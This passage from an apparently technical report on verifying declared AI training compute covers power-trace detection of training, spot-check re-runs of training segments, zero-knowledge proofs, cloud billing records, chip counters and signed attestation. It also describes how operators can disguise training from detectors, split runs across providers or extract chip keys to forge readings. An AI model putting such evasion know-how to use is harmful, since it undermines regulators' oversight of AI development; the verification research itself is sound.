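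Kimpson and colleagues note that large batches of inference can have a similar rhythm, as can a power-control loop in the A100 itself, which repeats about 0.3 to 0.45 times per second. Batteries that smooth the power a data centre draws from the grid could also flatten the training cycle, in which case the verifier would have to put its meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Detection when operators try to hide training

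All four studies also tested their detectors against operators who try to disguise training. The table gives results for strategies that the detector hadn't learned from, except in the last row, where the detector doesn't learn from examples of training.

| Study | Strategies tested | Training detected in most cases | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 20 families | 92.2% on average | 42.6% |
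| Gargiulo and Kulp | 4 | at least 99% for three of the four | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 5 | at least 99.9% of windows | at least 99.9% of windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | 8, plus a variant | at least 95% in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of five-minute recordings |

Kimpson's signature check has the best figures, but its tests were easier because they left out the strategy that worked best in the two classifier studies, and because the operator didn't adjust its behaviour to the detector. Rahman and Tajdari, by contrast, gave the evading side access to an earlier version of their classifier in the last of five rounds.

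In the simulated data centre, detection improves with time because a real run lasts much longer than a single five-minute recording. The most effective strategy hid training in 73% of these recordings, but a test that combined a whole day of them caught 87% of runs. This test would also give a false alarm on about 0.1% of days without a large training run.

Hiding the kind of work a chip is doing also makes training less efficient. The strategies in Gargiulo and Kulp's study reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The best one in the simulation wouldn't reduce speed, but it made training less effective. In a real test with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss, or 81% more after tuning the optimiser. A less effective version needed 267% more. If a large model also needed 93% more compute, a run that normally takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP would take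 1.5 × 10^25 and cross the EU threshold. Nobody has measured how much extra compute is needed at that scale.

### What does this add to a compute declaration?

Recognising training gives the verifier an independent figure for training time, one input to the hardware-based estimate. With a probe on each chip, the verifier can also count the chips. If a developer declares 20 days of training on 8,000 H100s and the probes show 30 days, the declaration leaves out a third of the chip-hours.

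Chip-hours alone don't determine total compute, since 8,000 H100s running for 30 days can fall above or below the EU threshold, as shown earlier. Even in FP8 at 60% utilisation, though, those chips would perform only about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the verifier can rule out much larger totals.

A building-level meter gives less information, because it measures the combined power of all the chips. It can show when a large synchronised run took place, but the number of chips it used would have to come from the operator's records or a separate estimate.

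The rhythm might also help check the number of training tokens, although none of the four studies tests this. Each cycle is one training step, so a cluster that completes one per second for 30 days performs about 2.6 million steps. Multiplying this by the tokens per step, a figure that would still come from the developer, gives a total to compare with the declared token count. The step count could also be compared with the step counter in the optimiser state. The simulated detector measures frequency in intervals of 0.0625 cycles per second, about 6% of the frequency of a one-second cycle, so a rough count seems feasible.

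A detector would class synthetic data generation as inference, although the EU total includes it, and failed experiments as training, although the total excludes them. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text and updating the model, and none of the four studies lists it among its training workloads. For a model like Beam, which spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, a detector might miss much of the time that counts towards the total.

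### Can a trace reveal the number format?

None of the four studies tries to identify the number format, and no other published study appears to have done it for training. Gargiulo and Kulp's public recordings include matrix multiplications in FP16, BF16 and INT8, ten of each, but their classifier puts them all in the non-AI class. Anyone could use these recordings to check whether the three formats look different.

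Earlier research on small GPUs gives one reason to think outside measurements might show what kind of work a chip is doing. *BarraCUDA* (2023), a study of how such chips leak a model's weights, notes that FP16 and INT8 versions of the same type of layer use different chip instructions. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) uses data-centre chips' built-in counters, which track FP16, FP32, FP64 and Tensor Core activity separately, but an outside probe has no access to them.

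The number format affects both power draw and timing. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* reports that on a GB200, native FP32 multiplication drew less power than FP32 multiplication built from BF16 operations, but took more than twice as long. Training should show similar differences. Suppose a BF16 training step spends 800 milliseconds on multiplication at high power, then 200 milliseconds on gradient exchange and the optimiser update at low power. If FP8 halves the multiplication time, the low-power share of the step rises from 20% to 33%.

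Other settings can produce the same pattern, though. If the FP8 run uses twice as many tokens per step, the multiplication takes 800 milliseconds again and the share returns to 20%. The power level is ambiguous too, because the energy per operation depends on the format, the data values and the supply voltage. Kimpson and colleagues point out in their A100 study that a meter outside the chip can't measure any of these three directly.

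An experiment could settle whether the format is still recognisable. Researchers would train the same models in BF16, FP8 and FP4 on one chip and record the current. They would then fit a classifier to the recordings from some of the models and test it on the recordings from the others. With equal numbers of recordings in each format, random guessing would be right a third of the time. If they used 17 models and made ten five-second recordings per model and format, like Gargiulo and Kulp, they would need only about 43 minutes of recordings.

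The details would determine whether the result meant anything:

- **Chip.** It needs fast units for all three formats. A GB200 has them, but an H200 has no FP4 units.
- **Model size.** The models must be large enough to keep the chip busy. *AutoBCI* (2026) trained three small brain-signal networks on a Blackwell GPU, and BF16 was no faster than FP32 for any of them. In *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026), FP8 multiplication was faster than BF16 only in the layer with the most data, and slower in the other layers tested.
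- **Repeated sessions.** The same sleep study found that energy use varied by up to 33% between sessions on the same GPU model. If researchers recorded all the BF16 runs on one day and all the FP8 runs on another, the classifier might learn to recognise the day.
- **Varied settings.** The recordings should cover different numbers of tokens per step and different clock speeds. If accuracy then falls to about 33%, the classifier had learned to recognise speed, not format.
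- **Simulated FP4.** Some runs should round values to FP4 but multiply them in BF16. If the classifier calls these runs BF16, it is detecting the arithmetic units and not the rounding.
- **Probe.** It should capture steady current as well as changes. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe only measures changes, and their classifier ignores the absolute level, which could be a clue to the format.

A signature check might be easier, because the verifier already knows which format the developer declared. The verifier could record a model training in BF16, then see whether training the same model in FP8 or FP4 sets off an alarm. Kimpson tested the method only with inference and idling as the declared work, so it is still unknown whether the method can tell two kinds of training apart.

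### From one chip to a cluster

Rahman and Tajdari report the only measurements from several chips working together. Their classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on servers with up to eight GPUs, where data exchange between chips provided additional clues. Their largest training runs used models with 70 billion parameters. The two current-probe studies each used a single H200. Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,400 times as many parameters as Kimpson's model, and Meta trained it on 16,384 chips.

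The training cycle should be easier to detect in a cluster's power draw than in a single chip's. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed the power of one A100, which has no other chips to exchange gradients with, by only a few watts out of about 370. When N chips train in step, the power changes from their cycles add up in proportion to N, while unsynchronised fluctuations, such as those from each chip's power control, grow roughly with the square root of N. With 10,000 chips, the training cycle would be about 100 times stronger relative to those fluctuations than on one chip.

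False alarms may be a bigger problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled about 3% of non-training windows as training. At that rate, a cluster of 8,000 chips doing only inference would have about 245 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. At Kimpson's rate of one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the same cluster would raise about 900 alarms per hour. A verifier could react only when many chips raise alarms together, as they would in a large training run. But chips serving the same model may also raise false alarms together.

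Results on identifying the number format would carry over from one chip to a cluster less easily than results on detecting training. On a cluster, the length of the low-power phase depends on the network and the number of chips as well as the format, so a classifier trained on data from one chip could mistake a slow network for a faster format. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on several GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment.

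## Does re-running part of the training settle the matter?

A verifier can re-run randomly chosen pieces of a training run to check that the declared data, code and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. This is the most direct test of the declared number of training tokens. It should also expose many false declarations of number format, though no published study appears to have tried using it for this. Re-running can't show that the developer did no other training.

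### How a spot check works

Jia and colleagues proposed the idea in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted it to check compliance with rules on large training runs. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order of use, and checkpoints from regular intervals. Checking precision would also require the settings to state the number format of every multiplication.

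1. **Commit.** The developer gives the verifier hashes of the transcript. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes, so the verifier can detect later alterations without having seen the contents. The developer can hand over the hashes of the settings and data before training starts.
2. **Select.** The verifier picks segments of the run at random. Each segment goes from one checkpoint to the next.
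3. **Re-run.** The developer loads the starting checkpoint, the settings and the data onto a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both parties trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats the training up to the next checkpoint.
4. **Compare.** The verifier accepts the segment if the two sets of weights are close enough:

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert < \varepsilon$$

W is the developer's weights at the end of the segment, W′ is the weights from the re-run, and ε is the tolerance. The bars denote distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. The checkpoints must also include the optimiser state, because the next training step depends on it.

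### How many segments are enough?

If a fraction f of the segments is false, a randomly chosen one is honest with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all honest with probability (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment, the verifier needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

| False share of segments | Segments to re-run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
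| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This assumes that a re-run always recognises a false segment. If it did so only half the time, the 59 would rise to 119.

A falsely declared format usually affects most of a run, so a very small random sample of segments is likely to include an affected one. Suppose a developer followed NVIDIA's schedule, with FP4 for the first 82% of training and BF16 for the rest, but declared BF16 throughout. Two random segments would include at least one FP4 segment with a probability of about 97%, but recognising it as FP4 is harder than sampling it.

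Shorter segments reduce the compute needed for the check but require more checkpoints. The table applies the 59-segment check to Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s running in BF16 at 40% utilisation. A checkpoint takes up about 4.9 TB if the weights and the optimiser's two running averages are all stored in FP32.

| Checkpoints | Compute to re-run 59 segments (FLOP) | Time on the trusted cluster | Storage |
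|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 66 days | 4.9 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 6.6 days | 49 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 16 hours | 490 petabytes |

With 10,000 checkpoints, the re-runs add only 0.6% to the training compute. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead, so storage may be the bigger obstacle.

### What makes a transcript believable?

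Later research showed that false transcripts can pass the early proof-of-learning checks. Shavit points out that a developer under investigation is also better able to produce one than the impostor Jia and colleagues considered, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on a false one than on the training itself.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed stricter rules called proof-of-training-data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe the main ones in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The initial weights and the order of the data must come from a random process that the verifier can check, and each checkpoint should show signs of having memorised the data it trained on most recently.

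Baker and colleagues call these defences powerful but note that experiments with them have been limited. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) object in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that the memorisation test relies on models temporarily overfitting their data, which may not always happen.

A fixed random order is also impossible when the model generates its own training data as it trains, as in reinforcement learning. These rules would leave out a large part of the training for a model like Beam, whose reinforcement learning may have used three times as many chip-hours as its pre-training.

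If only a few segments of a transcript are false, random sampling would probably miss them. If one of 10,000 segments is false, a sample of 59 has a 0.6% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that need little enough computation to apply to every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights. They would also check that the declared code has the structure of ordinary training.

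### Why honest re-runs disagree

Even an honest developer's weights may not match the re-run, because different chips add numbers in different orders. The resulting differences can survive rounding to a narrower format. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, adding 10.02, 13.162813 and 0.2 in FP32 and then rounding to FP16 gives either 23.375 or 23.390625, depending on the order of addition.

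The order of additions varies because chip models with different numbers of arithmetic units and different cache sizes split up a matrix multiplication differently. The next layer and the next training step then start from slightly different numbers. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights when they repeated a run on the same GPU model with deterministic settings, but on a different GPU model the weights drifted apart as training went on.

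Over ten pairs of models, they found that the weights from different GPU types ended up a distance of 1.1 apart, whereas changing the order of the training data produced a distance of 133. For their small FP32 models, hardware differences affected the weights far less than this change to the training procedure.

### Making different chips agree

Srivastava and colleagues wanted to remove the hardware differences completely. In their scheme, a client pays a company to train a model and can later ask a trusted auditor to repeat the training on the auditor's own chips. If both runs produce exactly the same weights, the auditor only has to compare hashes.

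Their method computes in a higher precision than the model needs and rounds the result after every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. In their experiments, they computed each layer in FP64, a 64-bit format, and rounded the result to FP32. The differences between chips mostly affect the last digits of an FP64 number, so the rounding removes them.

Rounding fails to make the two runs match when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two FP32 numbers. If the runs rounded to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's chip might compute 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor's computes 2.5001 and rounds to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too, getting 2.

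But the auditor shouldn't copy every rounding decision. If the trainer's chip computes 2.0001 and the auditor's computes 1.9999, both values already round to 2. The trainer's value was rounded down, and copying "down" would take the auditor's value to 1. The trainer avoids this by recording "ignore" whenever a value is already close to its rounded result.

To compare the runs, each side builds a Merkle tree by hashing its checkpoints and combining the hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole run. If the final hashes differ, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, that takes ten comparisons. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

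Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on an image-recognition model, ResNet-50, and a small language model, GPT-2. They used three NVIDIA GPUs: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Training | from scratch, 100 passes over 50,000 images | fine-tuning, one pass over 1.1 million tokens |
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
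| Time per step for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections by the auditor per step | about 25 | about 21 |

The weights matched exactly for every pairing of trainer and auditor GPUs. Rounding to FP32 without the log didn't achieve this, even though the auditor needed the log for fewer than one value in ten million.

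The log's size is the main obstacle to using the method on large models. For ResNet-50, the log for the whole run takes up about 7.5 TB, while the finished weights take up 92 MB. Llama 3.1 405B computes roughly 40 million layer outputs and gradients per token. At the method's 1.6 bits per value, the log for 15.6 trillion tokens would be about 120 exabytes, or 120 million TB. A developer whose own chips can repeat a segment exactly could create logs only for the segments the verifier picks, but 59 segments out of 10,000 would still need 0.7 exabytes. Predicting which values need a log entry would eliminate almost all of this storage, and Srivastava and colleagues list this as a goal for future research.

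The tests did not include 16-bit or 8-bit training, or runs spread over many chips. Ordinary BF16 training already adds products in FP32 and rounds the results to BF16, so a BF16 version might not need slower multiplications. It would still need a way to keep the FP32 master weights and gradient sums identical.

### What reproducibility costs on one type of chip

A simpler approach is to re-run the segment on the same chip model with software that always adds numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured the cost on eight H100s training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model:

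| Text length (tokens) | Ordinary step | Reproducible step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time comes from the backward pass of attention, where the reproducible version took 23% to 82% longer. The other matrix multiplications added only about 0.8% to the step time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that DASH, a scheduling method by Qiang and colleagues (2026), makes reproducible attention 1.28 times as fast.

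The slowdown could be larger in a frontier run. Developers often split each layer's multiplications among the chips in a server, which then add up their partial results. For large amounts of data, the reproducible settings for this step cut the speed of the links between chips by 64% or more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, but they expect custom software to avoid most of this slowdown.

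None of this makes an H100 produce the same results as a different chip. The trusted cluster therefore needs the same chip model as the original run, and its software has to add partial results in the same order as the original, much larger cluster did. Shavit warns that keeping compatible clusters available could be quite difficult.

### Can a re-run expose a false format?

Nobody seems to have trained a segment in BF16, re-run it in FP8 or FP4, and measured how far apart the weights end up. The formats' rounding errors give a rough idea of what to expect. In a sum of many products with random signs, the typical relative error from rounding the inputs is about 0.6 times the format's largest relative rounding error. The table compares this error with the effect of adding 16,384 products in a different order with FP32 accumulators. All four figures are estimates.

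| Cause of the difference | Typical relative difference in one result |
|---|---|
| Different order of additions | 0.0003% |
| Rounding the inputs to BF16 | 0.2% |
| Rounding the inputs to FP8 (E4M3) | 4% |
| Rounding the inputs to FP4 | 15% |

For a single multiplication, the number format affects the result thousands of times more than the order of additions does. This gap shrinks as the numbers pass through the model, because a tiny difference occasionally makes a value round to the neighbouring BF16 number. After many layers, two runs that both use BF16 could differ by about as much as BF16's rounding error. FP8's error would still be 16 times as large and FP4's 64 times, so re-running one training step should easily distinguish either format from BF16.

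Other pairs of formats differ less. FP4's rounding error is only four times FP8's, and NVFP4 and MXFP4 differ only in their scales. A re-run might not reliably distinguish NVFP4 from MXFP4 unless it is exact.

Longer segments are harder to judge because differences between the re-run and the original build up from step to step. Suppose honest re-runs of a 1,000-step segment on another chip model can end up 20 units from the original weights. The verifier has to set the tolerance above 20, or it will accuse honest developers. If training the segment in FP8 instead of BF16 changes the final weights by only 15 units, a developer that declared BF16 but used FP8 would pass.

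The distance of 1.1 between GPU types isn't a safe guide to the right tolerance, because it comes from FP32 training. BF16's rounding errors are about 65,000 times as large.

A verifier who wants to check the format should therefore re-run very short segments, ideally single steps. It could also compare the intermediate results of each layer, which Baker and colleagues suggest as a general safeguard against false transcripts. Alternatively, it could re-run the same step in BF16, FP8 and FP4 and see which result comes closest to the developer's weights. This roughly triples the work but doesn't depend on choosing the right tolerance. It should also be much more sensitive than comparing losses, which is what NVIDIA did with its BF16 branches, because it uses billions of weights instead of one average.

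FP4 training is also harder to check by re-running because NVIDIA's recipe rounds gradients up or down at random. Two runs of the same training steps with different random numbers would differ by about as much as the FP4 rounding error. The developer would have to declare how it generated those numbers, and a shared seed (the starting value for a random-number generator) may not be enough. Srivastava and colleagues found that different GPU types produced different random numbers from the same seed when a program requested more than 40,960 at once. They solved this by making smaller requests.

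### What exact reproducibility would change

If an honest re-run always gave exactly the same weights, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. Training in another format would almost certainly change at least some of the bits, so the hashes of the weights wouldn't match.

Hardware faults can make an honest segment fail an exact comparison, because chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or 100 to 1,000 events in a run of 10 million chip-hours. If each event changed the weights in a different one of 10,000 segments, 1% to 10% of honest segments would fail. A sample of 59 would contain about 0.6 to 6 such failures on average. One mismatch therefore doesn't prove that a declaration is false, but the verifier could still recognise a false format because it would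 make nearly every affected segment fail.

Even an exact match may not show which arithmetic units the chips used. If a developer only simulated FP4, as NVIDIA did in early experiments, a re-run could still confirm the FP4 rounding. The H100 sums FP8 products at low precision, which suggests that FP4 and BF16 units may add products differently. If so, the two might give different results.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

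A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation is correct without revealing the data or the model. It could replace the trusted cluster, where many developers might not want to put their weights.

Earlier systems for proving training steps were far too slow for large models. Srivastava and colleagues cite one that needed 22 minutes to prove a single step on 16 images for a 10-million-parameter network. Their own method needed about 6 seconds for a comparable step, but it requires an auditor whom everyone trusts.

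The earlier systems also can't verify a number format. Their mathematics requires exact sums, so they convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic and prove a different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that checks the actual floating-point operations by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and mantissa.

Before training, the developer commits to the initial weights, the dataset, and a specification of the architecture, number formats, rounding rule, order of additions and chip model. During training, it publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. A separate device records hashes of the traffic between servers, so the evidence doesn't come only from the developer.

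The auditor later picks a step and some of its intermediate values. The developer repeats the calculation and produces a proof that the BF16 multiplications and FP32 additions, in the declared order, give exactly the committed values. If the auditor picks 4,605 random entries from a matrix, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the matrix's entries is about 10^−20. FP8 rounding would probably change almost all the entries in the matrix, so a false declaration of BF16 should fail after very few checks.

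The proofs could also include a running total of FLOP, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof once the total exceeded a limit declared in advance. If the run exchanged data between servers at every step, the traffic device could count the steps independently.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimated cost |
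|---|---|
| Reproducible training | 1.6% to 8.2% of the budget |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5% to 1.5% of the budget |
| Proof of one declared operation | about $12 |
| Proof of one full training step | about $14,000 |
| A mix of about 10,600 proofs of different sizes | about $326,000 |

If the run has 100,000 steps, each costs $1,000 on average, so proving a full step would cost about 14 times as much as running it. Re-running the step directly is much cheaper, but it needs the trusted cluster.

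Except for the measured times for reproducible training, these figures mostly describe a system that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of their plan and say failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They estimate a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

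The design also covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and only pre-training in BF16 with FP32 sums. It could in principle handle Llama 3.1 405B, but not DeepSeek-V3 or Nemotron 3 Ultra, which are mixture-of-experts models trained largely in FP8 and NVFP4 respectively. Mixture-of-experts models need extra proofs of which experts processed each token. FP8 and FP4 would need new arithmetic circuits, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave to future study.

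INT8 training would be easier to check in one respect, because sums of whole numbers are exact as long as they don't overflow. Chips therefore get the same result whatever order they add the numbers in, and the verifier could use much faster mathematical checks. However, no frontier developer is known to pre-train entirely in INT8.

### What re-running leaves open

Re-execution can verify both inputs to the parameter-based estimate. The architecture determines the number of active parameters, and the number of training tokens is the tokens per segment multiplied by the number of segments. Outsiders otherwise have no direct source for the token count. If 59 randomly chosen segments all match when re-run, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the declared segments are false.

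The initial weights need the same scrutiny as the segments. If they don't come from a published random seed, the transcript may start partway through a longer run, and the declared total would leave out the compute used before that point.

A matching re-run shows that the declared calculation leads to the declared weights. It doesn't show how many chip-hours the original run took, since the developer may have used slower software or repeated calculations to save memory. The verifier can also measure the energy the re-run uses. As described above, this makes a power meter more informative, but only if the verifier knows the original chips' clock speed.

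A transcript also does not cover all the compute that counts towards the EU threshold. A re-run treats synthetic data as an input, so every training segment could match even if the declaration left out the compute used to generate that data.

Re-running part of the declared training also wouldn't reveal a second model trained on other chips. Shavit acknowledges that a company could publish a verified transcript of one run and still have trained undisclosed models. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared work as a separate task, in which the verifier compares the compute that the declared work accounts for with the total compute the data centre's chips performed.

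## Which records and signed chip readings could a verifier rely on?

Cloud providers' billing records are the best evidence currently available of how many chips a developer used and for how long. They don't show the number format, so a verifier can use them to put an upper limit on the size of a training run but not to determine its actual size. Chips have counters that record some of their activity, but whoever runs the chips can reset them. Current GPUs can also sign statements about their identity and firmware, but not about how many operations they performed or in which format.

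### What cloud providers record

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six computing providers and reviewed a sample of privacy policies to find out which records a regulator could use.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers keep it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | chip type, number of chips, hours of use | yes | hardly or not at all |
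| Cluster | power, traffic between servers | yes | by changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
| Server | chip utilisation, memory traffic | some do | as for cluster records |
| Workload | code, data, training settings | no, by design | not applicable |

The number format is one of the training settings, so a provider normally has no record of it.

A provider can use the billing data to calculate what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, the hardware-based estimate for all the customer's chips at an assumed utilisation. An empirical budget replaces the assumption with readings such as chip utilisation or memory traffic.

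Either budget usually gives only an upper limit on the compute a single run could have used. A customer that rents 10,000 chips for three months gets the same invoice whether it trains one large model, trains several small ones or runs a chatbot. Activity readings exclude idle time but include failed experiments and repeated calculations, which the European Commission leaves out of the training compute total.

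The theoretical budget is a safe upper limit only if the provider assumes a fast enough number format. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but they don't give the peak rate they used. With the same running time and utilisation, about 38,000 chips would be enough at the BF16 peak rate, and about 19,000 at the FP8 peak rate. A provider that only flagged customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss customers who reached 10^26 operations with these smaller clusters.

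Network records can tighten the limit. The network's layout shows which servers could have worked on the same job, and metered traffic in and out of a cluster can show whether machines elsewhere took part. If a customer rented two 8,000-chip clusters with only a slow link between them, an ordinary training run probably used only one of them. This inference gets weaker as developers get better at training across distant sites.

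A developer can also split a run between providers. If it performs 6 × 10^24 operations at one provider and then 6 × 10^24 at another, neither sees a run above the EU threshold. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, so that they can identify a customer with enough chips to cross a threshold even if it leaves before doing so. Someone would still have to combine the providers' records and establish that both accounts belong to the same company.

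### When the provider isn't independent or is abroad

Billing records are good evidence because the provider needs them to get paid and has no obvious reason to understate them. This doesn't hold when the developer owns the data centre, because there may be no invoice and the same company produces both the declaration and the records behind it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same record-keeping rules to internal computing divisions, which would at least give a regulator documents to request. The regulator would still have to get independent evidence from chip suppliers, electricity bills or its own sensors.

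Location is another obstacle for the EU, because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to research cited by Erben and colleagues. Compelling a foreign cloud company to hand over records would require cooperation from its government or enforcement of EU law abroad. As a voluntary alternative, Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer ask its cloud provider for the records and submit them as proof of compliance.

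This could work well for an honest developer with one provider. But a developer that chooses which records to submit can leave out a second provider, so the records would support the declared chip-hours without showing that the developer used no others.

### What a chip's own counters show

Engineers use a chip's performance counters to find out why a program is slow. Data-centre chips count FP16, FP32, FP64 and Tensor Core activity separately. NVIDIA's monitoring software, DCGM, reports each type of activity as a share of time.

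These readings don't identify the training format, because Tensor Cores do the matrix multiplications in BF16, FP8, FP4 and INT8 alike. DCGM also has separate readings for integer, half-precision and FP64 Tensor Core activity. These could distinguish INT8 from BF16, but none is specific to FP8 or FP4.

A verifier also can't count operations from an activity reading alone, because the chip's speed depends on the number format. If a Rubin chip's Tensor Cores are active 40% of the time, it could be performing 1.6 petaFLOP/s in BF16 or 14 petaFLOP/s in FP4.

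NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for tuning small pieces of code, gives more detail. It can list the instructions a program executes, which differ between 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit multiplication. But it slows the program down considerably, often by running the same piece of code several times, so it is unsuited to monitoring months of training. A verifier could use it during a short re-run to check whether the declared code uses the declared arithmetic units.

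A counter would be weak evidence if the operator could change it, even if it had a separate reading for every format. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can directly control and reset performance counters. The operator also runs the software that collects the readings and can edit the log afterwards. Readings collected by an independent cloud provider are more credible, because the developer would have to make the provider's tools record false readings.

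O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that users can't reset. Some of these meters would need to keep their value when the chip loses power. Writing every change to permanent memory would be too slow and would wear the memory out, so the chip could save the count once an hour and use a small store of electricity to save it again if the power fails.

To let a verifier check a declared format, a chip would need to count operations separately for each input format. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for counting clock cycles, on the grounds that they are easy to track and difficult to falsify. But in the same number of cycles, a chip can perform half as many operations in BF16 as in FP8. They also list separate meters for floating-point and integer units, which would distinguish INT8 from FP8 but not FP8 from BF16.

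### What a signed reading proves

A digital signature lets a verifier check which chip produced a reading and whether anyone has altered it since. The usual procedure, called remote attestation, has four steps:

1. **Key.** The chip holds a private key that never leaves it. Outsiders have the matching public key, along with a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
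2. **Measurement.** The chip computes hashes of its firmware and security settings.
3. **Signature.** The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements. The random number prevents the operator from sending an old answer.
4. **Check.** The verifier checks the signature and certificate, then compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

NVIDIA has offered attestation since the H100, as part of confidential computing. Confidential computing runs a customer's work in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, so that the cloud provider can't read the data. The attestation is a signed statement showing that the GPU is genuine, runs the expected firmware and has its protection switched on. It doesn't cover operation counts or number formats, so an H100 that had trained in FP8 for a month could give the same measurements as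 one that had been idle.

Attestation might still establish the format indirectly, if it covers the training software as well as the firmware. A processor that manages the GPUs could sign a hash of the training program and its settings, including the format of each layer. The verifier would review the program and settings and confirm that they match the signed hash. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on software that uses attestation to produce a credible record of how a model was trained.

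The main weakness of signed chip readings is that the operator has physical access to the chip. Confidential computing mostly protects customers from other software and from the cloud provider's staff. O'Gara and colleagues warn that current trusted execution environments aren't designed for operators who can work on the hardware unsupervised. An operator that extracts the chip's private key can sign any reading it likes. A signature also doesn't help if the chip's meter is wrong, because the chip would put a valid signature on a false count.

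A company that faces fines and public embarrassment may not risk breaking open thousands of GPUs to misstate its training compute, but a government that wants a military advantage might. Existing attestation could therefore be useful for domestic regulation long before rival states would accept it.

### Signed compute accounting

The simplest proposal combines secure meters with attestation. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip generates a key pair and shares the public key before training. During the run, a protected part of the chip reads the meters and signs the totals. The verifier checks the signatures and adds up the totals from all the chips.

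The verifier has to trust the meter, the key storage and the connection between them. It also has to know that it has readings from every chip. If a developer trains on 10,000 chips and submits signed totals from 8,000, every signature is valid but a fifth of the compute is missing.

Encrypted links between chips could give a verifier a list of all the chips that worked together, provided each chip exchanges data only with chips whose identities it has checked. An operator might get around this by compromising only a few chips and using them to pass averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters.

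The proposal came out of a 2024 workshop and is still a list of components and open research questions. O'Gara and colleagues don't estimate its cost, but say that major changes to chip design could take several years to reach production. They see more promise in methods that work on existing chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which all data going in or out passes through. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the signing key is deleted, and the AI chip could also be permanently disabled.

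The guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to each result that leaves the chip. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^18 FLOP to the same set of gradients, their receipts combine into one for 9 × 10^18 FLOP. The chip that receives the gradients adds its own work to the total, and this continues until the finished model has a receipt for its whole training. The developer can then prove a statement such as "this model took less than 10^25 FLOP" without revealing the exact figure.

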